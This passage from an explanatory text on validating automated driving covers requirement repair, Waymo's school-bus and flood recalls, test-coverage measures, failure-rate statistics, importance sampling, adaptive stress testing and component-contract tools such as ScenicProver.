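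They tested seven versions of the method on 12 requirements from six case studies and report that it produced correct and useful repairs. "Correct" here means only that all the recorded runs satisfy the new rule. A new run could still exceed 4,800, and even a rule that no run ever breaks could permit something dangerous.

The method assumes that engineers have already decided to change the requirement rather than the system. That decision needs a reason other than the failed test. For example, Fremont and colleagues gave TaxiNet ten seconds to reach the centreline because an aircraft that starts 8 metres away cannot be within 1.5 metres immediately. Raising the 1.5-metre limit to 5 metres because TaxiNet often strayed that far would have improved the pass rate without making the aircraft safer.

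### A recall that may not have fixed the problem

All these repairs need testing after the system goes into use, as a recent Waymo case illustrates. In the United States, drivers must stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and an extended stop arm. In October 2025, NHTSA opened an inquiry after an empty Waymo car drove around a stopped school bus in Atlanta.

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) gives Waymo's explanation for a recall it filed in December. Waymo's cars had long had a feature that kept them from obstructing buses and other priority vehicles. A software version released in August changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. As a result, a car that had correctly stopped for a school bus could classify itself as obstructing the bus and drive on. The feature had not caused this behaviour before the update, so the fault came from its interaction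 with the changed prediction software.

The fix made the software prioritize staying stopped for a school bus over getting out of its way. Waymo installed it between 5 and 17 November 2025, and the recall covered 3,067 vehicles. The company knew of 12 traffic citations linked to the fault and no collisions. Waymo states that it validated the new software before installing it but does not describe the tests. Nothing in the report indicates that it used counterexample-guided retraining or the other methods described here.

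Waymo's robotaxis continued to pass stopped school buses. The school district in Austin, Texas, told CBS News that Waymo had received its 20th citation of the school year by 1 December (*U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses*, 2025). The district had asked Waymo to stop operating while students were getting on and off buses, and said the company had refused.

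At least one later incident had a different immediate cause. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account by the US transport accident investigator, describes a Waymo car that stopped for a bus in Austin on 12 January 2026. The car prompted a human assistant in another US state to say whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. A test of the driving software alone would not have revealed this failure, because the closed loop included the assistant.

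On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a further inquiry into whether the recall had worked. The agency says that most of the incidents identified in its original investigation occurred after 17 November 2025, when Waymo had finished installing the fix. That does not mean the fix had no effect, because NHTSA's notice gives no rate per mile or per week, and the period after the fix is much longer than the period before it.

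Waymo says it has made significant improvements and has received no citations since March 2026, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). If the incidents also stopped in March, most of them happened within about four months of the fix, and the fix can't have reduced the weekly number of incidents by much more than half. NHTSA has not yet determined what caused the later incidents, so they may include failures of the original repair, mistakes by remote assistants and unidentified faults.

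## Covering rare environmental conditions

Engineers have to test a repaired system again, and the new tests are only useful if they include the conditions in which it might still fail. Random tests mostly produce ordinary scenes, and thousands of them might not include a rare condition such as a flooded road.

### Why tests miss a rare condition

A scenario program may include a condition but give it a low probability. If standing water appears in one scene in a thousand, the chance that 1,000 random tests contain no water is 0.999^1000, or about 37%. It takes about 3,000 tests to have a 95% chance of at least one wet scene, and one scene is weak evidence of how well the car handles water. The tester can instead add a constraint that puts water in every scene, but the share of tests that fail then no longer reflects how often the car would fail in ordinary use.

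Large fleets regularly encounter rare conditions. The Los Angeles Times article *Waymo recalls thousands of its driverless cars* reports that Waymo provides over half a million trips a week. At that rate, a condition that occurs on one trip in a million would arise about once every two weeks, but 1,000 randomly sampled simulated trips would have only a 0.1% chance of including it.

Some rare conditions are unusual combinations of ordinary values. Suppose darkness, rain, roadworks, a cyclist and a lorry each appear independently in a fifth of the scenes. All five then appear together in about one scene in 3,125. A tester who checks the features one at a time would not notice how rare the combination is, because each feature appears often.

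The model may also leave out a condition, and then neither more tests nor a different sampler will produce it. Somebody has to think of the condition or find it in records of real driving.

### Combinations of features

Combinatorial testing requires the tests to include every combination of values for every k features, where k is a small number such as 2 or 3. The coverage is

k-wise coverage = combinations of k values that appear in at least one test / all possible combinations of k values

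For n features with v values each, the denominator is C(n, k) × v^k, where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k features out of n.

Ten features with five values each have 5^10 = 9,765,625 full combinations. At a minute per test, running them all would take more than 18 years. But there are only 1,125 pairs of values from different features, because there are 45 ways to choose two features and each choice allows 25 pairs. There are 15,000 combinations of values from three features.

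A single test includes 45 of the 1,125 pairs, one for each choice of two features. Covering all 25 pairs for any two features takes at least 25 tests, and for six features 25 tests are enough. If the values of each feature are numbered from 0 to 4, there is one test for each of the 25 combinations of two such numbers, a and b. Each test sets the six features to the remainders of a, b, a + b, a + 2b, a + 3b and a + 4b after division by 5. The values of any two features determine a and b, so each of their 25 pairs occurs exactly once.

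Ten features need at most 50 tests. In the first 25, the last four features copy the first four. These tests cover every pair of values for every two features, except most pairs between a feature and its copy. The next 25 tests supply the missing pairs, with one test for each pair of values (a, b) that sets the first six features to a and the last four to b.

Random sampling does nearly as well if all values are equally likely. After 100 random tests, each pair has a 1.7% chance of being absent, so about 19 of the 1,125 would be missing. But if one value has a probability of only 0.001, most pairs that include it would be missing.

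A set of tests can include every pair of values and still miss a failure that needs three conditions at once. If a car fails only in fog, at night and behind a lorry, the tests may never combine all three. For any three features, 50 tests can include at most 50 of the 125 combinations of values, and covering every combination takes at least 125 tests.

Testers also have to exclude impossible combinations of conditions, such as heavy rain from a cloudless sky, from the total used to calculate coverage. Otherwise coverage can never reach 100%, and testers can't tell which gaps matter.

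### Gaps between continuous values

Speed and distance have no short list of values. Testers can divide them into ranges and count combinations as before, but a car might pass at 31 miles per hour and fail at 39, and both speeds could fall in the same range. Dispersion instead measures the largest untested gap:

dispersion = max over x of ( min over i of d(x, xᵢ) )

Here x is any permitted condition, xᵢ is the i-th test and d is the distance between them. The dispersion is the largest distance from a permitted condition to its nearest test. A low value means that no permitted condition is far from a test. A related definition uses the volume of the largest box that contains no test.

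In the earlier example of Halton sampling, the first six tests had speeds of 20, 10, 30, 5, 25 and 15 miles per hour, from a range of 0 to 40. The speed furthest from its nearest test is 40, so the dispersion is 10 miles per hour. The seventh Halton speed is 35, which lowers the dispersion to 5.

The number of tests needed for low dispersion grows exponentially with the number of features. Suppose each feature runs from 0 to 1, and the distance between two conditions is their difference on whichever feature differs most. Bringing every condition within 0.1 of a test takes five tests for one feature, 25 for two, and 5^10 (9,765,625) for ten. Achieving low dispersion is therefore practical only for a few continuous features at a time.

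The two measures can be used together. Goyal and colleagues describe Paracosm, a tool for programming simulated driving tests. It measures k-wise coverage for discrete features and dispersion for continuous ones, and it picks discrete values at random and continuous values by Halton sampling.

### Covering sequences of traffic

Two scenes with the same weather and cars can unfold very differently. VIVAS (Goyal et al., 2023), which uses a model checker to generate scenarios, therefore measures coverage of how traffic moves.

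The model places a three-by-three grid around the car under test, which occupies the middle cell. Two other cars can each be in any of the eight remaining cells. A scenario specifies the cells of these two cars at two different times, so there are 8^4 = 4,096 possible scenarios. The researchers selected 144 they considered interesting, and the model checker found a way for the cars to perform all of them.

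They then ran each scenario three times in the CARLA simulator, with the other cars starting slightly ahead of, level with or slightly behind the car under test. InterFuser, a learned driving agent with three cameras and a laser scanner, drove the car under test. A scenario counted as covered only if the simulated cars reached the planned cells in the planned order. Collisions counted only if the car under test hit a vehicle in front of it.

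| Where the other cars started | Scenarios covered | Scenarios with a collision | Covered, with a collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 metres ahead | 68 of 144 | 3 | 2 |
| Level | 73 of 144 | 17 | 4 |
| 3.5 metres behind | 45 of 144 | 54 | 19 |
| Any of the three | 81 of 144 | 61 | 25 |

Coverage was 100% in the model but 56% in the simulator. Goyal and colleagues attribute this mainly to differences between the two. The model limited acceleration to 5.6 metres per second squared, for example, while some of CARLA's vehicles reached 12. The model also assumed that the car under test would hold a steady speed, but InterFuser did not.

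The starting position with the lowest coverage produced by far the most collisions. In 36 of the 61 scenarios with a collision, the collisions happened only in runs that did not follow the plan. Goyal and colleagues exclude these runs from the coverage figure but still report them to the user, which seems right, since a crash can reveal a fault even when the run departs from the plan. Some crashes may also have lowered the coverage by keeping the cars from reaching their planned cells.

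All 432 simulations took place on one stretch of motorway at noon in clear weather, with only two cars. The 56% therefore refers only to the positions of those cars.

### Classifying recorded drives

Developers also have recordings of drives that nobody planned as tests. *Tree-Based Scenario Classification* (Schallau, Naujokat and colleagues, 2023) presents software that identifies which situations such recordings contain. The software cuts each drive into segments, such as crossing a junction or following a road between two junctions, and checks which features are present in each.

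A temporal-logic formula defines each feature. Some formulas allow brief exceptions. For example, a car counts as driving through a junction if it is in one for at least 80% of the segment. A pedestrian counts as crossing if, at some moment, they are in the car's lane and no more than 10 metres ahead.

The features present in a segment determine its scenario class. Suppose a car at a T-junction can turn left or go straight, with or without oncoming traffic and with or without a pedestrian crossing the road. That gives eight classes, and a recording of one left turn with oncoming traffic and a pedestrian covers one of them, or 12.5%.

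Some features are possible only when others are present, so Schallau and colleagues arrange them in a tree. They calculate the number of possible classes from the bottom up:

|q| = sum over G of the product of |q′| for every q′ in G

In this formula, |q| is the number of classes at a node q, and G runs through every permitted set of branches below q. A node with no branches counts as 1. For example, suppose a road is either a junction or a multi-lane road, pedestrians may cross on both, and overtaking is possible only on the multi-lane road. The junction allows two classes and the multi-lane road four, for a total of six. Treating these features as three independent choices would give eight, including two in which a car overtakes in the junction.

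The coverage measure is

scenario class coverage = classes observed / classes possible

For the experiment, Schallau and colleagues ran 100 five-minute simulations in CARLA, with random weather, times of day and maps, and up to 200 vehicles. They analysed every simulation once for each vehicle, treating that vehicle as the car under test. This produced 113,767 segments and 1,104 hours of driving from little more than eight hours of simulated time. Many of the segments share the same weather and traffic, so they are much less varied than 113,767 independent segments would be.

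The researchers calculated coverage for the whole tree and for smaller selections of features.

| Features in the tree | Coverage |
|---|---|
| Roads, lanes and signs | 100% |
| Environmental conditions and traffic density | 97% |
| Pedestrians crossing, in every environmental condition | Over 90% |
| Other road users | 72% |
| Roads, signs and other road users | 48% |
| All features | 26% |

The coverage measured for the same recordings ranges from 26% to 100%, depending on which features the tester counts, so a coverage figure means little without a list of those features.

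The recordings were also very repetitive. For roads, signs and other road users, the software found 175 classes, but 15 of them accounted for three quarters of all the segments. Overtaking occurred in only 0.25% of segments on multi-lane roads, or about 50. Further random driving would mostly have added examples of the common classes.

With all features included, 3,702 classes never occurred, too many to review one by one. Schallau and colleagues therefore looked for pairs of features that never occurred together. These included overtaking at a red light and heavy traffic at a stop sign. A tester could turn either pair into a new scenario.

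Another missing pair was overtaking and changing lane, which is odd because drivers usually change lane to overtake. The cause may be the way the formulas define overtaking or the way CARLA's autopilot drives, so testers should check for such causes before running simulations to fill a gap. The simulated towns had no temporary changes to the road, such as roadworks, so the tree had no features for them and their absence did not lower the coverage figure.

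### Why high coverage does not mean low risk

A class or pair usually counts as covered after a single test. If a car fails in 5% of the conditions within a class, one random test of that class has a 95% chance of passing. The tester would record the class as covered and probably not return to it.

Coverage also gives every class the same weight. Suppose the tests cover 99 of 100 classes, but the missing class is motorway driving in heavy rain, which makes up a tenth of the car's driving time. Coverage is 99%, although a tenth of the driving is untested. Testers also sometimes run many simulations to cover the last few classes, which turn out to be harmless or almost never occur.

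Searching for failures conflicts with raising coverage because active samplers tend to produce many similar failures. Testers who want to know both where the system fails and what they have left untested need to report failures and coverage separately.

A coverage measure is mainly useful for showing which listed conditions still need tests, but it cannot identify conditions missing from the list.

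### ISO 21448 and ISO 34502

Carmakers can compile that list using two international standards from 2022. ISO 21448 covers the "safety of the intended functionality", which concerns dangers that arise without any part breaking. For example, a camera dazzled by low sun may be working as designed, but the car may still miss a pedestrian.

In the standard, a "triggering condition" is a condition in a scenario that contributes to dangerous behaviour by setting off a reaction by the system. Low sun is an example. In Schallau and colleagues' summary of the approach, engineers identify relevant driving situations and possible triggers, then base tests on them.

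ISO 21448 divides scenarios according to whether they are known and whether they are hazardous. Engineers deal with known hazardous scenarios by improving the system or restricting its use. They also have to search for unknown hazardous scenarios, for example through road tests and randomised simulation. Since no one can list what is still unknown, the manufacturer has to argue that the remaining risk is acceptably low.

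If a scenario program gives a condition a low probability, engineers already know about the condition and can cover it by running more tests or changing the distribution. An unusual combination of values may be hazardous without anyone knowing, even if the program includes each value. Engineers may also be unaware of a condition that the program omits, or they may have left it out because the simulator cannot reproduce it.

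ISO 34502 describes a process for evaluating automated driving with test scenarios. It derives critical scenarios from things that can interfere with perception (such as glare), with the traffic around the vehicle (such as a car cutting in) or with control of the vehicle (such as a slippery surface). This gives engineers a reason to consider a condition before it has caused an accident. A flooded road could interfere with both perception and control, because a camera may not show how deep the water is and tyres can lose their grip.

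Each condition on the list also needs a requirement for how the car should respond. Without one, a test on a flooded road cannot distinguish a good response from a bad one.

### The flooded-road recall

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of road with a speed limit of 40 miles per hour. According to Waymo's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that might be impassable and drove on at reduced speed. FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo software recall issued after vehicle swept away by Texas floodwaters* reports that the flood swept the car away in the San Antonio area, but gives the date as 21 April.

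Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles because, on faster roads, they might slow down but not stop when they detected a flooded lane that they might be unable to cross. The software had therefore detected the hazard in San Antonio but responded to it incorrectly.

A few weeks later, a Waymo car in Austin seems to have made the opposite mistake. FOX 7 Austin reports that it blocked traffic, apparently because of water on the road, while human drivers in the next lane got through without trouble. The table applies three invented requirements to the two incidents, assuming that the water in Austin was the cause and was shallow enough to cross.

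| Requirement | San Antonio | Austin |
|---|---|---|
| Slow down on detecting flood water | Met | Met |
| Never enter standing water | Violated | Met |
| Stay out of water too deep to cross, and do not block the road for shallower water | Violated | Violated |

With the first requirement, a simulation of the San Antonio incident would pass, and the tester would record flooded roads as covered. Only the last requirement identifies both mistakes. To check it, the monitor needs the true water depth, which a simulator can supply if it models floods. The recall report does not describe Waymo's requirements or tests, so it does not show whether the company had tested this situation.

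Waymo first restricted where and when its cars could drive. On the day of the incident, it used weather controls and map changes to exclude conditions with a higher risk of flooding on faster roads. In May, NHTSA described these measures as an interim remedy in *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026) and told the company to submit an amended report describing the final remedy.

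The restriction could work only if Waymo knew about a flood in time. On 20 May, heavy rain and blocked storm drains flooded streets across Atlanta, and an empty Waymo car got stuck. Waymo said this happened before the National Weather Service had issued a flood warning, watch or advisory and before any of Waymo's own triggers took effect, according to FOX 5 Atlanta's *Waymo suspends Atlanta service after sudden downpour traps driverless car*.

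Rachael Knudsen, a videographer for the Atlanta Journal-Constitution, was riding in another car that got stuck three times, as she recounts in AJC's *Waymo Atlanta operations paused after robotaxis got stuck in flash floods* (2026). She said it once drove into a flooded road at normal speed. If so, the car may not have detected the water, whereas the car in San Antonio had detected it and slowed down. The two failures would need different repairs, but a coverage list with a single entry for flooded roads would not separate them. Knudsen also said that under a bridge the car chose the lane with more water, while other cars were getting through more easily in the next lane. A test that gives the whole road one water depth could not reproduce that mistake.

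Waymo suspended service in six US cities after that week's storms, according to Semafor's *Waymo suspends services in six US cities after flooding* (2026). Flooding disrupted service again in November. *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (Campbell, 2026) reports that several cars could not get through flooded streets during a storm and caused traffic jams, and the company paused service in San Francisco.

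A burst water main can flood a road on a dry day, when no forecast or rain alert would keep cars away from it. AJC asked Waymo how one of its cars would respond to such a flood, and the company did not answer.

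## Estimating how likely a failure is

Engineers also need to know how often a system will fail. They cannot estimate this directly from the results of an active search, because the sampler picks tests that are likely to fail, which makes the failure rate much higher than it would be in ordinary use.

### Why the share of failing tests is not a failure rate

Wang, Schlichting and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems*, simulated a car crossing an intersection while another vehicle approached from one of four directions. The car's sensor made random errors about the other vehicle's position and speed, and a run failed if the two vehicles collided. The researchers ran about 770 million random simulations over three weeks to measure the true failure rates. They also trained a diffusion model, a type of neural network best known for generating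 images, to generate sensor errors that cause collisions.

| Other vehicle came from | Failure rate in random runs | Share of the model's runs that failed |
|---|---|---|
| South | 0.000145% | 21.34% |
| West | 0.00217% | 0.94% |
| East | 0.00925% | 1.60% |
| North | 0.0757% | 0.48% |

Collisions with vehicles from the north are about 520 times as frequent as collisions with vehicles from the south, although the last column makes vehicles from the south look the most dangerous and those from the north the least. The researchers set the size of the sensor errors to produce enough failures to study, so none of these rates describes a real car.

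Suppose one run in a thousand has standing water on the road, and the car fails in 20% of those runs and in no others. Its failure rate is 0.001 × 0.2 = 0.0002, or one run in 5,000. If a sampler puts water in half of the tests, 10% of them fail, although the car is no more dangerous than before. *Diffusion-Guided Search via Exponential Tilting (DiffTilt)* (2026) analyses a similar case to find how long a search takes. If each test fails with probability p, it takes 1/p tests on average to find the first failure, or 5,000 random tests and 10 from the sampler in this example.

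### Random tests and confidence intervals

The simplest way to estimate a failure rate is to draw n tests at random from the scenario program and count the failures, k. The estimate is p̂ = k/n, and its 95% confidence interval is approximately

p̂ ± 1.96 √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n)

*On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues, 2025) gives an invented example in which 1,415 of 50,000 simulated scenarios include a near miss. The estimated rate is 2.83%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 2.7% to 3.0%. If testers repeated the whole experiment many times, about 95% of the intervals calculated this way would contain the true rate.

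Estimating the rate of a rare failure requires far more tests. For the car that fails in standing water, getting the standard error down to a tenth of the failure rate requires about 500,000 random runs, which would take nearly a year at one minute per run.

The formula breaks down when no test fails, because it gives an interval of zero width around zero. Testers can instead ask which failure rates would make such a result unlikely. If the true rate is p, all n tests pass with probability (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives

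p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 1,000 passes and no failures, testers can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 0.3%. For 99.9% confidence, the bound is about 6.9/n.

A bound of 0.3% is weak. The car in the example has an 82% chance of passing 1,000 random tests, and showing that a car's failure rate is below 0.0002 takes 15,000 tests without a failure.

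These bounds assume that the tests are independent draws from one distribution and that the system doesn't change during testing, so testers have to restart the count after a repair. They also have to choose the number of tests in advance, because if they check the result after every batch and stop as soon as the bound looks good, the actual confidence is lower than the stated 95%.

### Importance sampling

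Importance sampling lets testers run many dangerous tests and still estimate the ordinary failure rate. Let P(x) be the probability of test condition x in ordinary use and Q(x) its probability in the tests. Let I(x) be 1 if the system fails under x and 0 if it passes. The failure rate is

p = Σ P(x) I(x) = Σ Q(x) × [P(x)/Q(x)] × I(x)

The second sum multiplies and divides each term by Q(x), which changes nothing. But it is also the average of [P(x)/Q(x)] × I(x) over tests drawn from Q. Testers can therefore draw N tests from Q, give each failure the weight w(x) = P(x)/Q(x), and calculate

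p̂ = (1/N) Σ w(xᵢ) I(xᵢ)

In the example, water has a probability of 0.001 in ordinary use and 0.5 in the tests, so each failure in water has a weight of 0.001/0.5 = 0.002. Of 1,000 tests, about 500 include water and about 100 of those fail. The weights of these failures add up to about 0.2, and dividing by 1,000 gives about 0.0002, the correct failure rate.

The standard error is about 9.5% of the estimate. Random testing would need some 555,000 runs to be as precise.

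That precision depends on the car never failing on dry roads. A dry run has a weight of 0.999/0.5, or almost 2, so a single dry failure would raise the estimate from 0.0002 to about 0.0022. By the 3/n rule, 500 dry runs without a failure only show that the failure rate on dry roads is below 0.6%, 30 times the estimate. The tests therefore provide little information about failures that aren't caused by water, although they measure the danger from water well.

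Corso and colleagues describe an ideal test distribution for which the estimate has no variance. It contains only failures, in proportion to how often they occur in ordinary use. Every failure then has the weight p, so a single test would give p exactly. Testers cannot construct this distribution without already knowing p, but they can approximate it, for instance with cross-entropy sampling.

Testers also have to know Q(x) to calculate the weights. A fuzzer that mutates earlier scenarios usually cannot provide it, nor can a language model that proposes whole tests, so the failures they find cannot be weighted this way.

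### When the tests miss a kind of failure

The weighted estimate is correct on average only if Q gives some probability to every condition that can occur and cause a failure. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026), which applies importance sampling to language models, calls this the support condition.

Suppose the car also fails in 10% of runs with fog, and fog has a probability of 0.01 in ordinary use. This adds 0.001 to the failure rate, for a total of 0.0012. If the test distribution never includes fog, the estimate stays near 0.0002, and running more tests only narrows the confidence interval around that wrong value.

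Giving fog a tiny probability satisfies the support condition but hardly helps. If one test in 100,000 includes fog, a set of 1,000 tests has about a 0.1% chance of including a failure in fog. That failure would have a weight of 0.01/0.00001 = 1,000 and push the estimated failure rate above 1, which is impossible. The average estimate over many repetitions would be right, but about 999 out of 1,000 testers would get an estimate six times too low.

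Defensive sampling draws a fixed share of the tests from the ordinary distribution. If that share is a tenth, no weight can exceed 10. About one of 1,000 tests would then have fog, and it would probably pass. The cap on weights prevents absurd estimates, but testers can still miss the failure.

Recent work tries to address both problems. *Repulsive normalizing flow mixtures for adaptive importance sampling* (2026) combines defensive sampling with several learned test distributions that push each other apart, so they don't all concentrate on the same kind of failure. The paper reports accurate estimates of very small failure probabilities on a set of engineering reliability problems. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) points out that the reliability of a weighted estimate from few simulations is hard to judge, and proposes an estimator whose guarantees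 hold for a limited number of runs.

### Adaptive stress testing

Sometimes engineers mainly want to know which failure is most likely, so they can fix it first. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, 2018) presents a method for finding that failure and applies the method to a prototype aircraft collision avoidance system.

The method uses reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. At each time step, the program chooses a disturbance, such as a sensor error or a movement by another aircraft. According to *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (2020), the simulator then advances by one step and returns the likelihood of that disturbance and whether the system has failed. *Validation of Image-Based Neural Network Controllers through Adaptive Stress Testing* (2020) gives the reward as

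- 0 if the system has failed,
- log p(a) if the run continues, where p(a) is the likelihood of the disturbance a,
- −α − β × distance if the run ends without a failure, where the distance measures how far the system was from failing.

The program adds up the rewards for a run. If the disturbances are independent, their probabilities multiply, so the sum of their logarithms ranks runs by how likely they are. Suppose one crash requires three disturbances with a probability of 0.1 each, and another requires ten with a probability of 0.6 each. The totals are −6.9 and −5.1, so the program ranks the second crash higher, and it is about six times as likely as the first.

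The constants α and β are very large, so the program first learns to cause a crash and only then searches for a more likely one. With α = 1,000 and β = 100, a run that ends 2 metres short of a crash loses 1,200 points. The distance term reduces the penalty for runs that end closer to a crash, so the program can measure its progress.

Lee also describes a version that looks for failures in one system that do not occur in another. Engineers can use it to check whether a software update has introduced new weaknesses.

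The most likely failure may account for little of the total risk. Suppose its probability is one in a million, and a million other failing runs each have a probability of one in a billion. Together, the others are a thousand times as likely. Adaptive stress testing therefore helps engineers decide what to repair, but does not estimate the failure rate.

### Rare-event simulation of motorway driving

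In *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation*, O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues (2018) used importance sampling to estimate the failure rate of a complete driving system. They simulated about two kilometres of a Californian motorway, with five other vehicles around the car under test. To get a realistic distribution of ordinary driving behaviour, they trained neural networks to imitate human drivers recorded on the same road.

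A run counted as dangerous if the time to collision fell below a threshold. A cross-entropy search learned a test distribution in which dangerous runs were more common. In that distribution, other vehicles boxed the car in, and those behind it drove about 20% faster. The researchers limited how far the search could change the other drivers' behaviour, partly to keep that behaviour human-like.

O'Kelly and colleagues tested two learned driving programs, one of which used camera images. Their search produced 2 to 20 times as many dangerous runs as random sampling. They estimated the total speed-up over road testing at 10 to 300 times the number of processors, partly because the simulations ran faster than real time.

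The table shows their estimates for the program without a camera, as dangerous runs per million, with standard errors.

| Threshold | 1.3 million random runs | 100,000 random runs | 100,000 weighted runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.14 seconds | 12.4 ± 3.1 | 20 ± 14.1 | 19.8 ± 8.9 |
| 0.15 seconds | 80.6 ± 7.9 | 100 ± 31.6 | 66.1 ± 15 |
| 0.19 seconds | 1,330 ± 32 | 1,320 ± 115 | 1,080 ± 95 |
| 0.20 seconds | 1,860 ± 38 | 1,850 ± 136 | 1,640 ± 140 |

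Importance sampling clearly helped at the two lower thresholds, where dangerous runs are rarest. At 0.20 seconds, it was no more precise than random sampling. The weighted estimates are lower than those from the large random sample at three of the four thresholds, and at 0.19 seconds the gap is about 2.5 standard errors. The lower estimates could be due to chance, but we would also expect them if the learned distribution rarely produced some kinds of dangerous run.

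The comparison leaves out the simulations needed to learn the test distribution. With the published settings, learning it took 100 rounds of 5,000 simulations, or 500,000 in all, before the 100,000 in the table. The camera-based program needed only 20 rounds of 1,000, or 20,000 in all.

Like any failure rate, the estimate depends on how accurate the assumed distribution is, but O'Kelly and colleagues point out that even an inaccurate model of other drivers can help find dangerous situations.

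*Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, Nature, 2023) continued this line of work with reinforcement learning. Wang and colleagues group it with methods that train an adversary to cause collisions, and say such methods often need a lot of data or many simulations.

### Generating failures with diffusion models

Cross-entropy sampling usually represents failures with a simple distribution such as a bell curve, which fits badly when there are several separate kinds of failure. *Diffusion-Based Failure Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems* (Delecki, Schlichting and colleagues, 2024) instead uses a diffusion model, which learns to generate disturbances that lead to a requested robustness value. The researchers first train the model on random disturbances. They then repeatedly request lower robustness values,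 simulate the disturbances it generates, and retrain it on the runs that came closest to failure.

They compared three methods on five problems. In one, a spacecraft had to land on a pad despite sensor errors. Random testing put the failure rate at 0.000056%, but this took two billion simulations and the equivalent of 520 days on one processor core. The results below are for the lander and for an F-16 autopilot that has to avoid hitting the ground. Coverage is the share of failures found by random testing that were similar to at least one generated failure.

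| Method | Lander: runs that failed | Lander: coverage | F-16: runs that failed | F-16: coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion model | 67% | 88% | 69% | 98% |
| Adaptive stress testing | 91% | 3% | 41% | 0.2% |
| Cross-entropy | 0% | None | 42% | 34% |

Adaptive stress testing caused the most lander failures, but nearly all of them were alike, as expected from a method that searches for the single most likely failure.

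In this first study, the car in the driving problem always started in the same situation. Wang and colleagues extended the method to varied starting positions and speeds. Their results were less even, with coverage ranging from 43% for vehicles from the west to 90% for vehicles from the north. Cross-entropy sampling reached 24% to 48% coverage where it found failures, but it found none for vehicles from the south.

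Neither study uses the diffusion model to estimate a failure rate. Delecki and colleagues mention that such models could calculate the likelihood of the samples they generate, which importance sampling would need. A model with 43% coverage could give an estimate that is far too low if it almost never generates the failures it doesn't cover.

### The criticism of scenario-based testing

Carmakers often test with selected scenarios because driving enough miles to measure a very low crash rate would take too long. Zhao and colleagues argue that this practice lacks a statistical foundation. Testers have no principled rule for when to stop, and they cannot work out from a coverage figure how much risk remains. Finding more faults also does not necessarily make a car safer. In a study of large IBM systems, over 60% of the faults caused a failure only once in 5,000 years of operation on average,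 so repairing them would hardly have changed the failure rate.

Zhao and colleagues propose measuring the probability of failure in a scenario drawn at random from real operation. If θᵢ is the failure rate in scenarios of type i and Opᵢ is that type's share of real driving, the overall rate is

θ = Σ θᵢ Opᵢ

Suppose a car fails none of 100 merging tests, 1 of 100 left-turn tests and 20 of 100 flooded-road tests, which is 7% of all its tests. If merging, left turns and flooded roads make up 70%, 29.9% and 0.1% of its driving, its estimated failure rate is only about 0.3%, and most of that comes from left turns.

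They also compare selected scenarios with random driving as ways to find and repair a fault. In their model, the system has one fault, which engineers remove completely as soon as a test reveals it. Suppose there are 100 types of scenario and 1,000 tests. Selected testing gives each type 10 tests, while random testing distributes the tests in proportion to how often each type occurs in real driving.

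| Where the fault occurs | Chance that selected tests miss it | Chance that random tests miss it |
|---|---|---|
| A type with 0.1% of driving, in 20% of its scenarios | 11% | 82% |
| A type with 30% of driving, in 1% of its scenarios | 90% | 5% |

Selected scenarios work better for the rare type and random ones for the common type, so neither approach is always superior.

The argument also assumes that scenarios are independent, that the failure rate stays constant, and that the frequency of each scenario type is known, although it changes whenever there are new roads or roadworks. Repairs often do not remove a fault cleanly and can introduce new ones. Zhao and colleagues call their models a proof of concept and accept that testing alone cannot demonstrate the extremely low failure rates that cars need. They suggest combining test results with earlier evidence about the system, but leave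 open how to quantify that evidence.

### Combining evidence about components with ScenicProver

*ScenicProver* (Vin, Horowitz and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool for calculating the remaining risk for a distribution written in Scenic. The tool divides a system into components and gives each one a contract, which states what the component guarantees and under which assumptions. The evidence for a contract can be a set of simulations, a computer-checked formal proof, or an assumption such as a manufacturer's specification.

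For simulations, ScenicProver calculates a Clopper-Pearson bound, an exact bound that works for any number of failures. If two contracts hold with probabilities of at least p₁ and p₂, both hold together with a probability of at least

p₁ + p₂ − 1

because the chance that at least one fails cannot exceed the sum of their separate chances of failing. This is true even if the two failures are related.

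The first test case is an automatic brake that has to keep a car more than five metres from the car ahead. It takes the middle value of three distance estimates, from a radar, a laser and a camera. The radar's manufacturer guarantees that it is accurate if the car ahead is wide enough, and the laser's manufacturer guarantees the same if there is no rain or snow. When both guarantees apply, two of the three estimates are accurate, so the middle one is accurate too. These conditions make up 35% of the scenes. ScenicProver needs no simulations for them and can spend all its time on the rest.

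After eight hours, the analysis had shown that the distance estimate is accurate in at least 95.59% of runs. Vin and colleagues assumed that the brakes work as specified in at least 99% of runs. The brake as a whole therefore meets its requirement with a probability of at least 0.9559 + 0.99 − 1 = 94.59%, with 99.8% confidence. Without the manufacturers' guarantees, this lower bound was 91.55% after eight hours.

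Both figures probably understate how well the brake works, because a run counts as a failure if the distance estimate is ever wrong by more than 0.1 metres, and many such errors would not bring the car too close to the one ahead. Vin and colleagues describe the lower figure as the result of testing the whole system at once, but in the published output it too comes from checking the distance estimates rather than counting how often the car came too close.

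The second test case, a drone flying along a wall in wind, allows a clearer comparison because the researchers did test the complete drone. It passed all 1,752 simulations, which gives a lower bound of 99.61% on its pass rate at 99.9% confidence. ScenicProver used proofs and assumptions to cover 53% of the scenes. In the same eight hours, it ran 1,738 simulations and counted another 1,980 scenes as passed without simulating them. This raised the lower bound to 99.81%, which cut the upper bound on the failure rate by about half.

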